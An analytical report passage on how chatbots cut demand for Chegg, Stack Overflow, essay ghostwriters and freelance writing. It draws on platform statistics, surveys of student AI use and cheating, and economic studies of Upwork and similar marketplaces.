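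Chatbots probably started the decline and caused most of it, with AI Overviews making it noticeably worse from 2024. The sharp acceleration after 2024 does not show how much each contributed, because chatbots also became better and more popular in those years. The split matters more for generalizing from Chegg to other businesses, since a company that does not depend on search would be exposed only to chatbots. It makes no difference to whether language models hurt Chegg, because a language model also writes the Overviews.

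### Quizlet as a comparison

Comparing Chegg with Quizlet, another study service, gives some idea of what is specific to Chegg. Quizlet is best known for flashcards, which students use to memorise vocabulary and facts. It depends on the same students, who have the same chatbots and search engine. *Chegg loses 61% of web visits as chatbots gain 90.82% YoY* (Rijo, 2026) reports a search-marketing agency's estimates that, in the year to April 2026, visits to Chegg's website fell 61%, from 281 million to 108 million, while visits to Quizlet's fell about 29%, from 1.1 billion to 783 million.

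The 32-percentage-point gap is not an estimate of AI's effect. Strictly speaking, Quizlet is a poor comparison group, because chatbots can make flashcards and quiz students too. The figures also count website visits, which may not follow revenue closely.

But they do suggest that the product matters. A chatbot's answer to a homework problem fully replaces Chegg's, but someone who wants to remember 200 Spanish words still has to practise them, whatever software produced the list. The same agency estimates that the writing assistant Grammarly was down by only 15%, even though chatbots correct text very well. Part of the reason may be that Grammarly can work inside the program where people are already writing.

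### Stack Overflow's long decline and its collapse

Working programmers ask most of Stack Overflow's questions, so enrolment is irrelevant to its question counts. The site also has an unusually long record. The figures below are from PPC Land (2026), which took them from the site's public database.

| Year | New questions | Change on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 (peak year) | 2,183,926 | |
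| 2020 | 1,855,259 | +6% |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |

In March 2014, its busiest month, Stack Overflow received 207,204 questions. In July 2026 it received 1,442, which is 99.3% fewer. The true fall is probably a little larger, because the database leaves out deleted questions and there has been more time to delete the old ones. The July count was up from 1,076 in June, but one month is not enough to show that the decline has ended.

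Questions were already falling before ChatGPT, by 39% between 2016 and 2022. Most of that came after 2020, when the decline averaged about 15% a year. If we take this steeper rate and assume that it would have continued, the site would have received about 817,000 questions in 2025:

1,336,266 × 0.849³ ≈ 817,000

The actual number was 87% lower than this. So the older decline is real, but it explains little of the site's current state.

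Many users blame the site's culture for the decline. Stack Overflow is strict about what it accepts, and moderators and experienced users can close a question, which stops others from answering it. PPC Land cites research, by way of Wikipedia, which found that about 49% of 968 posts by newcomers met an obstacle such as closure, no response or an unexplained negative score. Users were complaining about the culture well before ChatGPT, and it may be one reason for the slow decline. But it can't explain why the decline suddenly became so much faster at the end of 2022, unless moderators became much harsher in the same few months.

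The two causes may have reinforced each other, though. Programmers who disliked the site had few alternatives until a chatbot appeared that would answer any question at once, however basic, and never close it as a duplicate. If so, Stack Overflow lost more than a friendlier site would have. This may partly explain why Reddit's advice communities kept their posters while Stack Overflow was losing its own.

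These counts cover only new questions. Many more people read Stack Overflow than write on it, and its archive of about 24 million questions is still online. The table does not count programmers who find an old answer through a search engine.

### Comparing Stack Overflow with similar sites

The projection above assumes that the old trend would have continued. To avoid relying on that assumption alone, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared Stack Overflow with four sites whose users had less reason or less opportunity to switch to ChatGPT. The comparison appears in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), the published version of their 2023 study.

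Two of the sites, the Russian version of Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault, are about programming but serve people in countries where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. Some people there used it anyway, through software that hides a user's location, but this took extra effort. The other two sites are Mathematics, for university-level questions, and MathOverflow, for research questions. ChatGPT was available to their users but was bad at mathematics. The free version scored in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school exams.

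They counted posts (questions and answers together) on each site for 48 weeks before the release and 25 weeks after it, and fitted the model

log(posts) = site + week + β × treated

The site term accounts for differences in size between the sites. The week term removes anything that affected all five sites in the same week, such as Christmas. "Treated" is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so β is the extra change on Stack Overflow. The estimate was −0.163. Since the model uses logarithms, this means that posts were e^(−0.163), or 85%, of what they would otherwise have been, an average fall of 15% over the six months. The effect grew to about 25% by the end of April 2023.

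The result held up without the Russian and Chinese sites. This is reassuring because Russia invaded Ukraine during the period before ChatGPT, which could easily have disrupted a site for Russian programmers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard 25% as a lower bound, since ChatGPT probably reduced posting on the comparison sites too.

The evidence is weaker for questions alone, which are all that the yearly figures count. The number of questions fell by 41% between 2022 and 2023, but the best causal estimate for the first six months is a fall of 10%. That estimate has a wide margin of error and is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

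The comparison also can't simply be extended to later years. By 2024 good models were available in Russia and China, some of them free to download, and the newer ones were much better at mathematics. The comparison sites may therefore have lost activity to AI too, so they no longer show what would have happened without it. This means most of Stack Overflow's collapse falls outside the period the study could measure. The evidence that AI caused the later losses is their size and timing, and the lack of any other explanation that comes close to accounting for them. That evidence is quite strong, but it is of a different kind from a comparison with unaffected sites.

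Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also compared users by how much they had posted before. Relative to the comparison sites, posts fell by about 8% among people who had never posted, about 22% among those with between 1 and 100 earlier posts, and 15% among those with more than 100. We would not expect this if ChatGPT only replaced beginners, although the researchers mention another study that found a sharp drop among new users. Experienced users mainly cut back on answering questions, possibly because people answer partly to be noticed and there were fewer people around to notice them.

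### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Simin Li of Tulane University and Neha Sharma of the Wharton School studied which questions had disappeared. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, they analysed about 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023. Each question on Stack Overflow has tags for its topics, such as a programming language and a database. Li and Sharma called a question novel if its tags had never appeared together before.

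After ChatGPT's release, questions on existing combinations of topics fell by 13.4%, or 10,669 a month, but questions with new combinations rose by 3.9%, or 1,672 a month. These figures imply that there would otherwise have been about 80,000 familiar questions and 43,000 novel ones a month. The total fell by about 9,000, or 7%, which is reasonably close to the 10% that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated with a different method.

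Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no change in the quality of posts, as measured by readers' votes. This is compatible with the result on new combinations of tags. A clear question about a common problem can get plenty of votes, and it is also the kind that a chatbot trained on years of similar questions will answer best. A question with a new combination of tags is not necessarily hard, since the person asking may just be using a tool that came out last month.

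Sharma's conclusion that the space left for people is "where problems haven't been solved before" was a fair description of 2023. Li and Sharma's figures imply that Stack Overflow was receiving about 44,500 novel questions a month then. In July 2026 it received 1,442 questions in total, so programmers must now be taking nearly all of their unfamiliar questions elsewhere too.

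## Student demand in usage records and surveys, including cheating

Chegg's accounts show when students stopped paying, but not why they had been paying. Some used its answers to understand a problem and others handed them in. Students' reasons for using chatbots are similarly unclear. This affects how far we can generalise from Chegg, because a student who only wants something to hand in may accept work that an employer or a client would send back.

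### What counts as misuse

Misuse-driven demand is demand from people who use a product in ways that break the rules they are bound by. Suppose three students have the same chemistry problem. Anna copies a chatbot's answer and hands it in as her own. Ben solves the problem himself and asks a chatbot to check his answer. Carla copies a chatbot's answer too, but her teacher lets the class use AI however they like.

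Anna's use is misuse at any school that expects students to do their own work. Ben's usually isn't, but it would be at a school that bans AI altogether. Carla's isn't misuse, even though she may learn as little as Anna. Anna and Carla might type the same message, so nobody could use a chatbot's records to tell them apart.

School rules on AI are often unclear. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) reports a survey of 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17. About 23% said their school bans AI, 33% said they may use it and understand the rules, and 9% said their school doesn't seem to have any rules. The other 35% didn't know or didn't understand the rules. A student who unknowingly breaks a rule still counts under the definition. The definition is therefore a poor measure of dishonesty, but a reasonable measure of how much demand would disappear if schools could enforce their rules.

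### Cheating before ChatGPT

Students were buying answers long before they could get them from a chatbot. Lancaster and Cotarlan (2021), in *Contract cheating by STEM students through a file sharing website*, counted the questions students posted to Chegg each day from September 2018 to August 2020 in computer science, physics, chemistry, and mechanical and electrical engineering. Between September and March, the daily average was 13% higher in the second year than in the first. Between April and August, after universities had moved their teaching and exams online, it was 196% higher, at about 20,000 questions a day, up from 6,800.

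Lancaster and Cotarlan think students were very likely using the site to cheat in exams. Some questions still showed the number of marks available, or contained numbers of the sort that online exams randomise for each student. Some students posted many short questions one after another, and answers could arrive before an exam ended.

This is good evidence that students cheated in exams through Chegg, but it doesn't show how many did. The totals combine exam questions with ordinary homework. Students who could no longer ask a classmate or visit a lecturer's office also had honest reasons to post more. The largest increase in chemistry, 326%, came in August, outside the main exam season at most universities.

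Chegg responds to the charge with its Honour Code, which states that the company does not support cheating, fraud or copyright infringement. If a university opens an investigation, Chegg may remove material or close an account. But Lancaster and Cotarlan found little evidence that it had closed any accounts, and no sign that it checked or delayed questions before its experts answered them.

The exam boom may partly explain why Chegg stopped growing a year before ChatGPT's release. Students who subscribed to get through unsupervised exams had less reason to pay once they were back in an exam hall. If so, some of the demand that Chegg lost in 2021 and 2022 came from misuse.

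A student could also pay someone to write a whole essay. The World (2020) reported Lancaster's estimate that the global trade in such work was worth more than $1 billion. Websites that matched students with writers could keep over 30% of the fee. The BBC's *The Kenyans who are helping the world to cheat* reports that many of the writers were in Kenya. The Next Web's *Kenya bet its graduates on gig work in 2022*, which summarises *New York Times* reporting, cites researchers' estimate that at least 40,000 people in Nairobi did other people's homework for money at the peak early this decade. One of them, Teresios Bundi, thinks he wrote more than 2,500 essays in twelve years. He also ran a business that hired students to write papers and charged $40 to $70 for each one.

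A ghostwriter named Langat said in 2023 that his income had dropped sharply at the beginning of the year, "because everyone had rushed to use the AI tools", but that the market had picked up again when lecturers learned to spot AI-written text (Prothom Alo). By 2026 the ghostwriting trade had shrunk to almost nothing. Most of the remaining work is editing AI-written papers so that detection software won't flag them, much like the post-editing that translators do. But one writer who drafts with AI and rewrites by hand told the *Times* that business was as good as ever.

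Some ghostwriters also lost work from other ghostwriters who switched to ChatGPT. According to an early report quoted on downes.ca, a writer called Collins used it to produce text he had previously bought from other freelancers. All this evidence comes from interviews and rough estimates, so we know much less about the size and timing of the losses in Nairobi than about Chegg's.

### The school calendar in ChatGPT's records

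The best figures on what replaced these services come from ChatGPT's records. According to OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026), Americans send ChatGPT more than 460 million messages a week about classwork and homework at the peak of the school year and more than 180 million in summer. The number rises on Sunday evenings. People aged 18 to 21 send about 30% of these messages.

The summer figure is about 61% below the peak. A drop of this size shows that the messages are mostly about schoolwork, because few other activities stop in June and pick up on Sunday evenings. But it isn't evidence of cheating, since honest homework follows the same calendar. The total would fall by 61% in the summer whether every message came from a student like Anna or from a student like Ben.

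OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet say how often these messages are productive practice rather than a search for quick answers. It reports that 58% of "self-testing" conversations included the learner's own attempt, but it had selected those conversations because people were testing themselves, so the percentage isn't evidence about homework in general.

The nearest published figure for how much ChatGPT use is schoolwork comes from a study by OpenAI and academic economists. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that the study drew a random sample of 1.58 million messages. About one message in ten involved tutoring, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. This is only a rough guide to schoolwork, because it includes adults learning for their own reasons and probably leaves out students who asked for a finished essay, since the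 study had a separate category for writing.

OpenAI's 2026 report doesn't give the total number of American messages, so we can't calculate a newer share from it. Dividing the 460 million by the 17.5 billion messages a week that people sent worldwide in mid-2025 would be a mistake, because the resulting 2.6% compares one country's homework messages with worldwide messages from a year earlier. If Americans sent a fifth of the 17.5 billion, for example, the share would be 13%, and growth in other uses since then would reduce it.

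The first summer after ChatGPT's release gives another rough estimate. American traffic to the website fell by 10.3% in June 2023, according to estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb in Pastis (2023), in *ChatGPT suddenly 'isn't booming anymore,' Google A.I. researcher says*. If schoolwork fell by 61% that month and nothing else changed, it must have made up about 17% of use:

0.103 / 0.61 ≈ 0.17

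Other uses were probably still growing in 2023, which would have hidden part of the decline, so the true share would be higher than the decline implies. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, attributed the dip to the summer holidays, which seems right. He also concluded that adoption was stagnating, but two years later ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users.

Much more dramatic figures have circulated since 2025. Futurism reported that ChatGPT use peaked at 97.4 billion tokens on 27 May 2025, during final exams. (A token is about four characters of text.) The daily average fell 54%, from 79.6 billion tokens in May to 36.7 billion in June. *ChatGPT use is picking up again* (Giles, 2025) repeated the figures as a measure of daily ChatGPT use.

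The token figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' AI models. Most of these requests come from developers' software. A student who opens ChatGPT in a browser doesn't go through OpenRouter, so the figures don't measure ChatGPT use. They are also far too small to include it. People were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day at the time, so even the daily peak of 97.4 billion tokens would allow only 39 tokens, or about 156 characters, for each message and its reply together.

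The weekly pattern also doesn't fit homework. OpenRouter's figures dipped at weekends, as we would expect if people were using the software at work, whereas OpenAI's homework messages climb on Sunday evenings. Schoolwork would have to make up more than half of total use for the end of term to cut it by 54%. A few large customers switching to another model could produce the same drop.

### What students say they do

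Surveys can ask about copying directly. In the Common Sense Media survey, which took place in April and May 2026, 70% of teenagers said they used AI for schoolwork. Of *those*, 63% said they got answers from it, so the figure for all teenagers is about 44%. The 63% combines three kinds of use, and students could choose more than one:

| What they do with the answer | Share of teenage AI users | Share of all teenagers (calculated) |
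|---|---|---|
| Fix or improve it using what they know | 35% | about 25% |
| Rewrite it to sound like them | 31% | about 22% |
| Use it as it is | 25% | about 18% |

The last row is closest to what Anna does, although it also includes students like Carla. About 77% of the AI users got help without asking for the answer, for example by checking finished work or looking for ideas. Since 63% and 77% add up to 140%, at least 40% of the AI users must do both.

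Another 2026 survey, by the organisation Britebound, had similar results. Education Week (2026) reports that 61% used AI to find answers to homework problems and 24% to draft papers.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun et al., 2026) cites surveys in which American high-school students admitted to about as much cheating after ChatGPT's release as before it. The true figures may be higher, because few students like to admit that they cheat. Surveys designed to make admitting it less embarrassing have found that 20% to 34% of college students used AI to cheat, but not how often they did so. If the high-school figures are right, AI mostly gave students who already cheated a new way to do it. But students may also have stopped thinking of some kinds of copying as cheating.

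### Signs of copying in homework records

Rismanchian and colleagues looked for copying in the records of ALEKS, a mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. Most of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. They used 3.2 million records of students working on problems between 2015 and 2025 to compare word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds, but a graph problem is much harder to give to a chatbot because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen.

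After ChatGPT's release, the time high-school students spent on word problems fell steadily compared with graph problems, by a total of 31% over eleven quarters. The fall was 27% among college students and 9% among middle-school students, and there was no detectable change among ten-year-olds. Before ChatGPT, older students had been getting slightly slower at word problems, so the earlier trend can't explain the fall.

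Rismanchian and colleagues compared supervised and unsupervised results on a placement test that many American colleges use. The time students spent on word problems fell by 12% relative to graph problems when they took the test unsupervised, but didn't fall when someone was watching. This is better evidence of cheating than any seasonal pattern, because supervision should make little difference to students who have really become faster at word problems, perhaps because a chatbot taught them well.

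These percentages are not the share of students who copy. The researchers averaged the logarithm of the time spent, so the share of copied answers, s, depends on how long copying takes:

s = ln(1 − 0.31) / ln(r)

where r is the time it takes to copy an answer as a fraction of the normal time. If copying takes a tenth of the normal time, about 16% of the answers would have to be copies. If it takes half, the figure is about 54%.

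Students also seem to have learned less. On supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would have had a 60% chance of answering correctly would now have about a 53% chance. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 2% to 44%. On unsupervised tests, these odds rose by 85%.

The largest study of homework and AI, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a single county in China. It drew on homework records, exam results and a survey about when each student had started using AI, and used difference-in-differences to compare AI users with students who never started. Six months or more after starting, AI users scored 18% higher on homework and finished an assignment in about 45 minutes instead of 64, but they scored 20% lower on monthly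 closed-book exams.

These percentages are relative to the average score of students who had not started using AI. If that average was 70 out of 100, a 20% loss is 14 marks, not 20. Strömberg and colleagues also express the loss as 1.4 standard deviations, which the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* calls extraordinarily large for education research. But that figure is based on each student's average across seven to nine subjects. These averages vary less between students than marks in a single subject do, so the same loss equals more standard deviations. In mathematics alone, the loss was 22%, or 0.84 standard deviations.

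The study's abstract also reports losses of 18% on the college entrance exam and 24% on the high school entrance exam among students who had used AI for at least two years. The average loss among all AI users was about 7%.

Strömberg and colleagues classify 81% of students who had used AI for more than five months as "outsourcing" their homework. They count a student as outsourcing if the student spent less than 50 minutes on an assignment, which hardly any student without AI did. They didn't observe anyone copying, but the label is probably right for most of these students, who had high homework marks and very low exam marks. It doesn't measure misuse, though, because the study doesn't report what each teacher allowed.

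The World Bank article points out that having parents move away for work might lead a student both to start using AI and to do worse at school. But this can't account for much of the effect, because only five students in the study saw their school performance fall by more than 20% over six months without using AI.

Using AI doesn't always reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, randomly gave some undergraduates access to AI while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test they took without it, and the gain was still there a week later. These students were supervised and had set time aside to learn, whereas a teenager at home can use AI to finish sooner and do something else.

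### Did cheating speed up adoption?

The reasons for crediting cheating with ChatGPT's fast start are each at least partly true, but they have more to do with schoolwork in general than with cheating. A student needs nobody's approval to use ChatGPT, the work doesn't have to be very good, only the student gets into trouble if it goes wrong, and there is a new deadline every week. A company, by contrast, has to choose a supplier, check the quality and worry about its customers.

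Students can use AI without their school buying it. In the Common Sense Media survey, 68% of teenage AI users used general tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork, and only 14% used AI tutors. When a school blocked an AI tool, 59% of the students affected used their own phone or laptop instead. But easy access is not enough for rapid adoption. In the Chinese county, few students used AI in 2023, although Chinese chatbots could already answer many school questions. Use rose sharply in September 2024 and January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released new models, and reached about 80% by June 2025.

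The claim that students don't need good work is only half right. They were already paying for mediocre answers before ChatGPT. Lancaster and Cotarlan cite a review of one homework site in which 56% of the solutions were worse than those in instructors' manuals. People Daily, a Kenyan newspaper, describes AI essays as often "good enough" for students with a deadline. But Harold, a student in Wisconsin, went back to paying African writers after a professor returned his ChatGPT essay, as told in Context's *Why pay ghost writers in Kenya when AI can do your essays?*

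Students need work that looks like their own. The Chinese students interviewed for *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026) rejected even correct solutions that used methods from outside the syllabus. This standard is lower than a professional's in some ways, but a chatbot can fail to meet it by giving an answer that is too advanced for the course.

Students probably risked cheating because they thought teachers were unlikely to catch them. The ALEKS results fit this explanation, since the signs of copying disappeared under supervision, although supervision also makes it physically harder to use a chatbot. Students needed nobody else's approval because they bore the risk themselves, but bearing a risk usually makes people more careful. The larger harm, a worse exam result, comes months later, and Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students may not realise AI was the cause.

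The weekly deadline has the most support. OpenAI's usage rises on Sunday evenings, as we would expect if students had work due on Monday, and students in the interviews said that when time was short, they wanted the answer first and had no energy for a long explanation. Regular homework also gives students plenty of practice with AI, but the Chinese students still took about six months after first using it to reach the full saving in homework time.

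Honest students also have weekly deadlines and don't need anyone's approval, so the argument makes a good case that schoolwork helped ChatGPT spread quickly, but a weaker case that cheating did. In ALEKS, the gap between word problems and graph problems, a sign of copying, kept widening for almost three years, which suggests that cheating grew along with adoption. If cheating had driven early adoption, the signs of copying should have risen sharply in early 2023.

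### How much of the demand is new

Paid services can account for only part of what students now ask chatbots. Chegg had 8.2 million subscribers in 2022. To match 460 million messages a week, each of them would have had to send 56. Suppose instead that every subscriber looked up ten problems a week, and that each problem would take two messages to a chatbot:

8.2 million × 10 × 2 = 164 million

This is about 36% of the peak. The estimate is generous because the 8.2 million includes everyone who subscribed during the year, not all of them were American, and ten problems is a lot for an average week.

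The essay trade adds little. If 40,000 writers in Nairobi each wrote three essays a day, as Bundi did on a busy day, they would produce 840,000 a week. Even at 20 messages per essay, that would be 17 million messages, or about 4% of the peak. So at least 60% of the schoolwork on ChatGPT probably didn't come from Chegg or Nairobi's ghostwriters, and the figure may well be above 80%. Other paid services, such as private tutors, may account for some of that work.

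Some student use of AI replaces free help. *Kids Are Turning to AI Before Adults for Homework Help* (Prothero, 2026) reports that nearly a quarter of 9- to 17-year-olds would ask a chatbot about schoolwork before asking a trusted adult. But in the Common Sense Media survey, only 10% of teenagers said they usually turned to an AI tool first when stuck, while 65% said they first tried to solve the problem themselves or asked another person.

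The largest part of this use probably replaces the student's own work. Chinese students saved 19 minutes of their own time on each assignment, and ALEKS users spent less of theirs on word problems. Nobody loses a job or a customer, so this doesn't count as displacement in the sense used here, however bad it may be for the student. The growth of AI homework is therefore a poor guide to how much paid work AI has taken. Chegg could lose most of its homework business to chatbots even if that business made up only a small part of their traffic.

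Teachers may now reduce demand for homework help. The 74's *The end of homework?* (2026) reports that teachers across the United States are cutting back, redesigning or dropping homework because of AI. Al Rabanera, who teaches mathematics in California, no longer sends home problems that students can paste into a chatbot, and gives them poster projects and design challenges in class instead. If many teachers do the same, Chegg will lose customers who never switched to a chatbot, so its later losses will be harder to attribute to students choosing AI over its experts.

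## Freelance platforms before and after ChatGPT

Freelance clients are a tougher test than students of whether AI can replace paid work, because clients have to use what they buy. A shop owner who puts a bad product description on her website, for example, may lose sales.

On marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr, clients hire strangers for small jobs like a blog post, a logo or a few hours of programming. Economists have used records from these sites to measure what happened after ChatGPT's release, with estimated losses ranging from 2% to more than 50%. The estimates probably differ mainly because the studies counted different things and used different comparisons. Writing is the easiest kind of work to compare across these studies because nearly all of them include it.

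### Why freelance work reacts early

A client on Upwork posts a job, freelancers bid for it, and the client hires one or more. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) collected the records of 49,610 Upwork freelancers. About 61% of their contracts paid a fixed price and the rest paid by the hour. Freelancers won an average of 2.17 contracts a quarter, but more than half of their quarterly totals were zero.

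Suppose a company employs a copywriter who spends a third of her time on product descriptions, and ChatGPT can now write them. The company still needs her for the rest of her work. It can give her other tasks, or wait until she leaves and not replace her, and either way its payroll may not change for a year or more. A company that buys its descriptions from a freelancer has nobody to dismiss, so it just stops posting the job, and the freelancer's loss appears in the marketplace's records within weeks.

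The drawback of evidence from freelance platforms is that freelance work isn't typical. A client who can describe a job to a stranger in a few lines can usually describe it to a chatbot too. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou published one of the first studies of Upwork after ChatGPT. They say in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* that their results may not fully capture what happens in traditional employment.

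### How much writing work disappeared

Hui and colleagues compared Upwork freelancers who did text-heavy work, such as copyediting and proofreading, with freelancers in occupations that they expected early AI tools to leave mostly alone, such as administrative services, video editing and data entry. Over the first six to eight months after ChatGPT's release, the text group's new monthly contracts fell by about 2% and their monthly earnings by about 5%. Together these figures imply that earnings per contract fell by about 3%:

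0.95 / 0.98 ≈ 0.97

This is approximate because some of a month's earnings come from contracts that began earlier. Hui and colleagues found losses of the same size among freelancers whose work overlapped with what image generators can do, after DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022. In both cases the losses were still growing when the data ended.

Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu counted the jobs clients posted rather than the contracts freelancers won, and found a much larger effect. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for the writing and coding work easiest to automate fell by 21% relative to manual-intensive work, according to Hasan's summary in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026). Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived.

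Ole Teutloff and colleagues used finer categories, sorting more than three million job posts on a large international platform into 116 skill groups, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market*. Posts for skills that ChatGPT can largely replace fell by about 24% relative to other jobs. Posts for real estate writing and "About us" pages fell the most, by more than 50%. Proofreading posts also fell, but posts in the group that covers creative writing and explainer videos increased.

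A freelance writer's losses depended heavily on what she wrote. An "About us" page is short, follows a familiar pattern and contains facts the client already knows, so the client can easily check a chatbot's version. An explainer video needs a script that holds people's attention, which is harder to get from a chatbot and harder to judge at a glance. Teutloff and colleagues also found that demand fell most steeply for jobs lasting one to three weeks, which fits this explanation because longer jobs tend to be more complex.

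The 50% fall, in real-estate writing and "About us" pages, was the largest measured among 116 groups. Estimates for small groups are noisy, so chance probably made the largest fall look bigger than it was. Judging AI's effects by Chegg has the same problem. The 24% figure is a safer guide to replaceable work in general.

### What happened to other kinds of work

*AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?*, by Qiao, Rui and Xiong, used monthly records from another large platform, from May 2022 to October 2023, and found that ChatGPT helped some freelancers. After ChatGPT's release, translators did less work and earned less, while web developers did more work and earned more. In an analysis that added eleven more markets, those that rely on producing text, such as writing, tended to lose, and those that need more problem-solving, such as software development and project management, tended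 to gain.

They explain this with a model in which AI does two things to freelancers. It lets them finish a job in less time, which lowers their costs, and it lets some clients do without them, which lowers what the market will pay. A simple version has n identical freelancers, each of whom earns a profit of

((A − c) / (n + 1))²

where A is the highest price any client would pay and c is the cost of doing one job. Suppose there are nine freelancers, A is $100 and c is $40. Each makes (60 / 10)², or $36. A first AI model cuts the cost to $20 and A to $95, and profit rises to $56. A better model cuts the cost to $10, but now many clients can manage alone and A drops to $70. Profit is back to $36. If the next model brings c to $5 and A to $45, profit falls to $16.

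Freelancers gain as long as their costs fall faster than A, but costs can't fall below zero, so better AI eventually starts to hurt them. Qiao and colleagues call this the inflection point, and argue that translators had passed it by late 2022 but web developers had not.

The model rules out any market losing work from the first ChatGPT and then gaining work from GPT-4. They tested this and found no such market. This is rather weak support, because GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT, and a market that was losing work in February would probably still be losing it in April for many reasons.

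The gain for programmers is less certain than the loss for writers. Demirci and colleagues found fewer job posts for easily automated coding, and Teutloff and colleagues found fewer for simple programming and for web design with JavaScript. These studies counted posts, whereas Qiao and colleagues followed freelancers' work and earnings. All three could be right if the easy jobs disappeared and the harder ones paid more.

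Freelancers also moved between kinds of work. In *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) used every job post, bid and transaction on a leading platform from September 2021 to August 2023. They grouped the jobs into small markets and compared those that had high AI exposure scores with the rest. Both jobs and bidders declined in the exposed markets, but jobs declined more, so each remaining job attracted more bids. For example, if 100 writing jobs attract 1,000 bids, and jobs then fall by 20% and bids by 10%, bids per job rise from 10 to 11.25.

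Competition grew most in programming, although demand there fell about as much as in other exposed markets. Liu and colleagues attribute this to freelancers from other fields who began bidding for programming jobs because ChatGPT could help them write code. Programming jobs also paid more, averaging $345 compared with $239 for other jobs. The freelancers who switched benefited, but most of them were already among the more successful in their old field. A writer with few good reviews was less likely to switch.

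Shun Yiu, Robert Seamans and Manav Raj studied how 312,143 freelancers bid for jobs before and after ChatGPT's release, Knowledge at Wharton reports. Total contracts and earnings on the platform held steady, but freelancers who had been active at least three months before the release made 51–62% fewer bids afterwards. They also found that copywriters and translators were more likely than other freelancers to move into entirely new categories of work.

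The bidding figure may greatly overstate ChatGPT's effect. A group chosen because its members were active on one date will be less active a year later in almost any market, since members can leave and nobody new can join. Meanwhile, new freelancers were joining in large numbers. So the figure doesn't conflict with the much smaller decline that Liu and colleagues found when they counted all bidders.

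### Why the estimates range from 2% to over 50%

The table lists the studies that give a size for the loss, including the one by Siddiq and Zhang, which covers the longest period.

| Study | Platform and period | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Upwork, first 6–8 months | Less affected occupations, such as data entry | Freelancers' contracts −2%, earnings −5% |
| Siddiq and Zhang | Upwork, January 2021 to March 2026 | Work with no AI exposure | Freelancers' contracts −7.0% in the most exposed category |
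| Demirci and colleagues | A leading platform, first 8 months | Manual-intensive work | Posts −21% for writing and coding, −17% for images |
| Teutloff and colleagues | A leading platform, before and after November 2022 | Work that AI assists or doesn't affect | Posts −24% for replaceable skills, over −50% for the worst-hit |

Some of the spread reflects how broad each category is. "Text-heavy work" on Upwork includes many jobs that ChatGPT could not do well in early 2023, which makes the category's overall loss smaller. In a narrow category such as "About us" pages, nearly every job was at risk.

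The difference in time periods seems to explain little of the gap between the two studies' estimates. Siddiq and Zhang found that contracts in translation, the most exposed category, were 9.6% lower in the last year of their data, more than three years after ChatGPT's release. That decline is larger than their 7.0% average for the whole period since the release, but less than half the decline Demirci and colleagues found in posts after eight months.

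Part of the reason is how Siddiq and Zhang measured contracts. They needed logarithms, and the logarithm of zero doesn't exist, so they added 1 to every freelancer's number of contracts. Their 7.0% is therefore a fall in *one plus* the number of contracts. For a freelancer with the average 2.17 contracts a quarter, it means

3.17 × 0.93 − 1 ≈ 1.95

which is 10% fewer contracts, not 7%. The 9.6% becomes about 14% in the same way. They also had no data on freelancers who closed their accounts before March 2026, and those people had probably lost more work than average.

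The difference between counting job posts and following freelancers matters even more because freelancers can switch to other kinds of work. Suppose 100 writers share 200 writing jobs a month, and 100 data-entry workers share 200 data-entry jobs. ChatGPT then removes 40 of the writing jobs, and 10 of the writers switch to data entry.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs per writer | 200 / 100 = 2.00 | 160 / 90 = 1.78 | −11.1% |
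| Jobs per data-entry worker | 200 / 100 = 2.00 | 200 / 110 = 1.82 | −9.1% |

When ten writers move into the comparison group's field, the difference-in-differences estimate is a loss of only 2 percentage points, even though clients have cut their demand for writing by 20%. The move leaves more work for each remaining writer and less for each person in the comparison group. Counting the ten movers as writers does not correct the estimate, which becomes 1.8 points. If eleven writers move, the measured effect almost vanishes, because everyone on the site has lost about 10% of their work.

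Counting job posts gives the right answer, because writing posts fell by 20% and data-entry posts didn't change, but it doesn't measure income. Some posts never lead to a contract, and if only those disappear, nobody loses pay.

The example shows that estimates of 2% for the average freelancer and 21% for posts can describe much the same event. It does not show that the true effect in the Upwork study was 20%, because it optimistically assumes that writers switch quickly and do as well in data entry as the people already there.

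ChatGPT may also have directly reduced work in the comparison groups. Hui and colleagues treated administrative services as mostly unaffected, but *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work* (Latif, 2026) estimates that AI will greatly change the work of virtual assistants, much of which is administrative. If ChatGPT was already reducing demand for administrative work in 2023, the 2% figure is too low for that reason as well.

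Demand for the kinds of writing that ChatGPT does well probably fell by about a fifth to a quarter, and by more for the most formulaic texts. The average freelancer in an affected occupation lost much less, at least in the first year.

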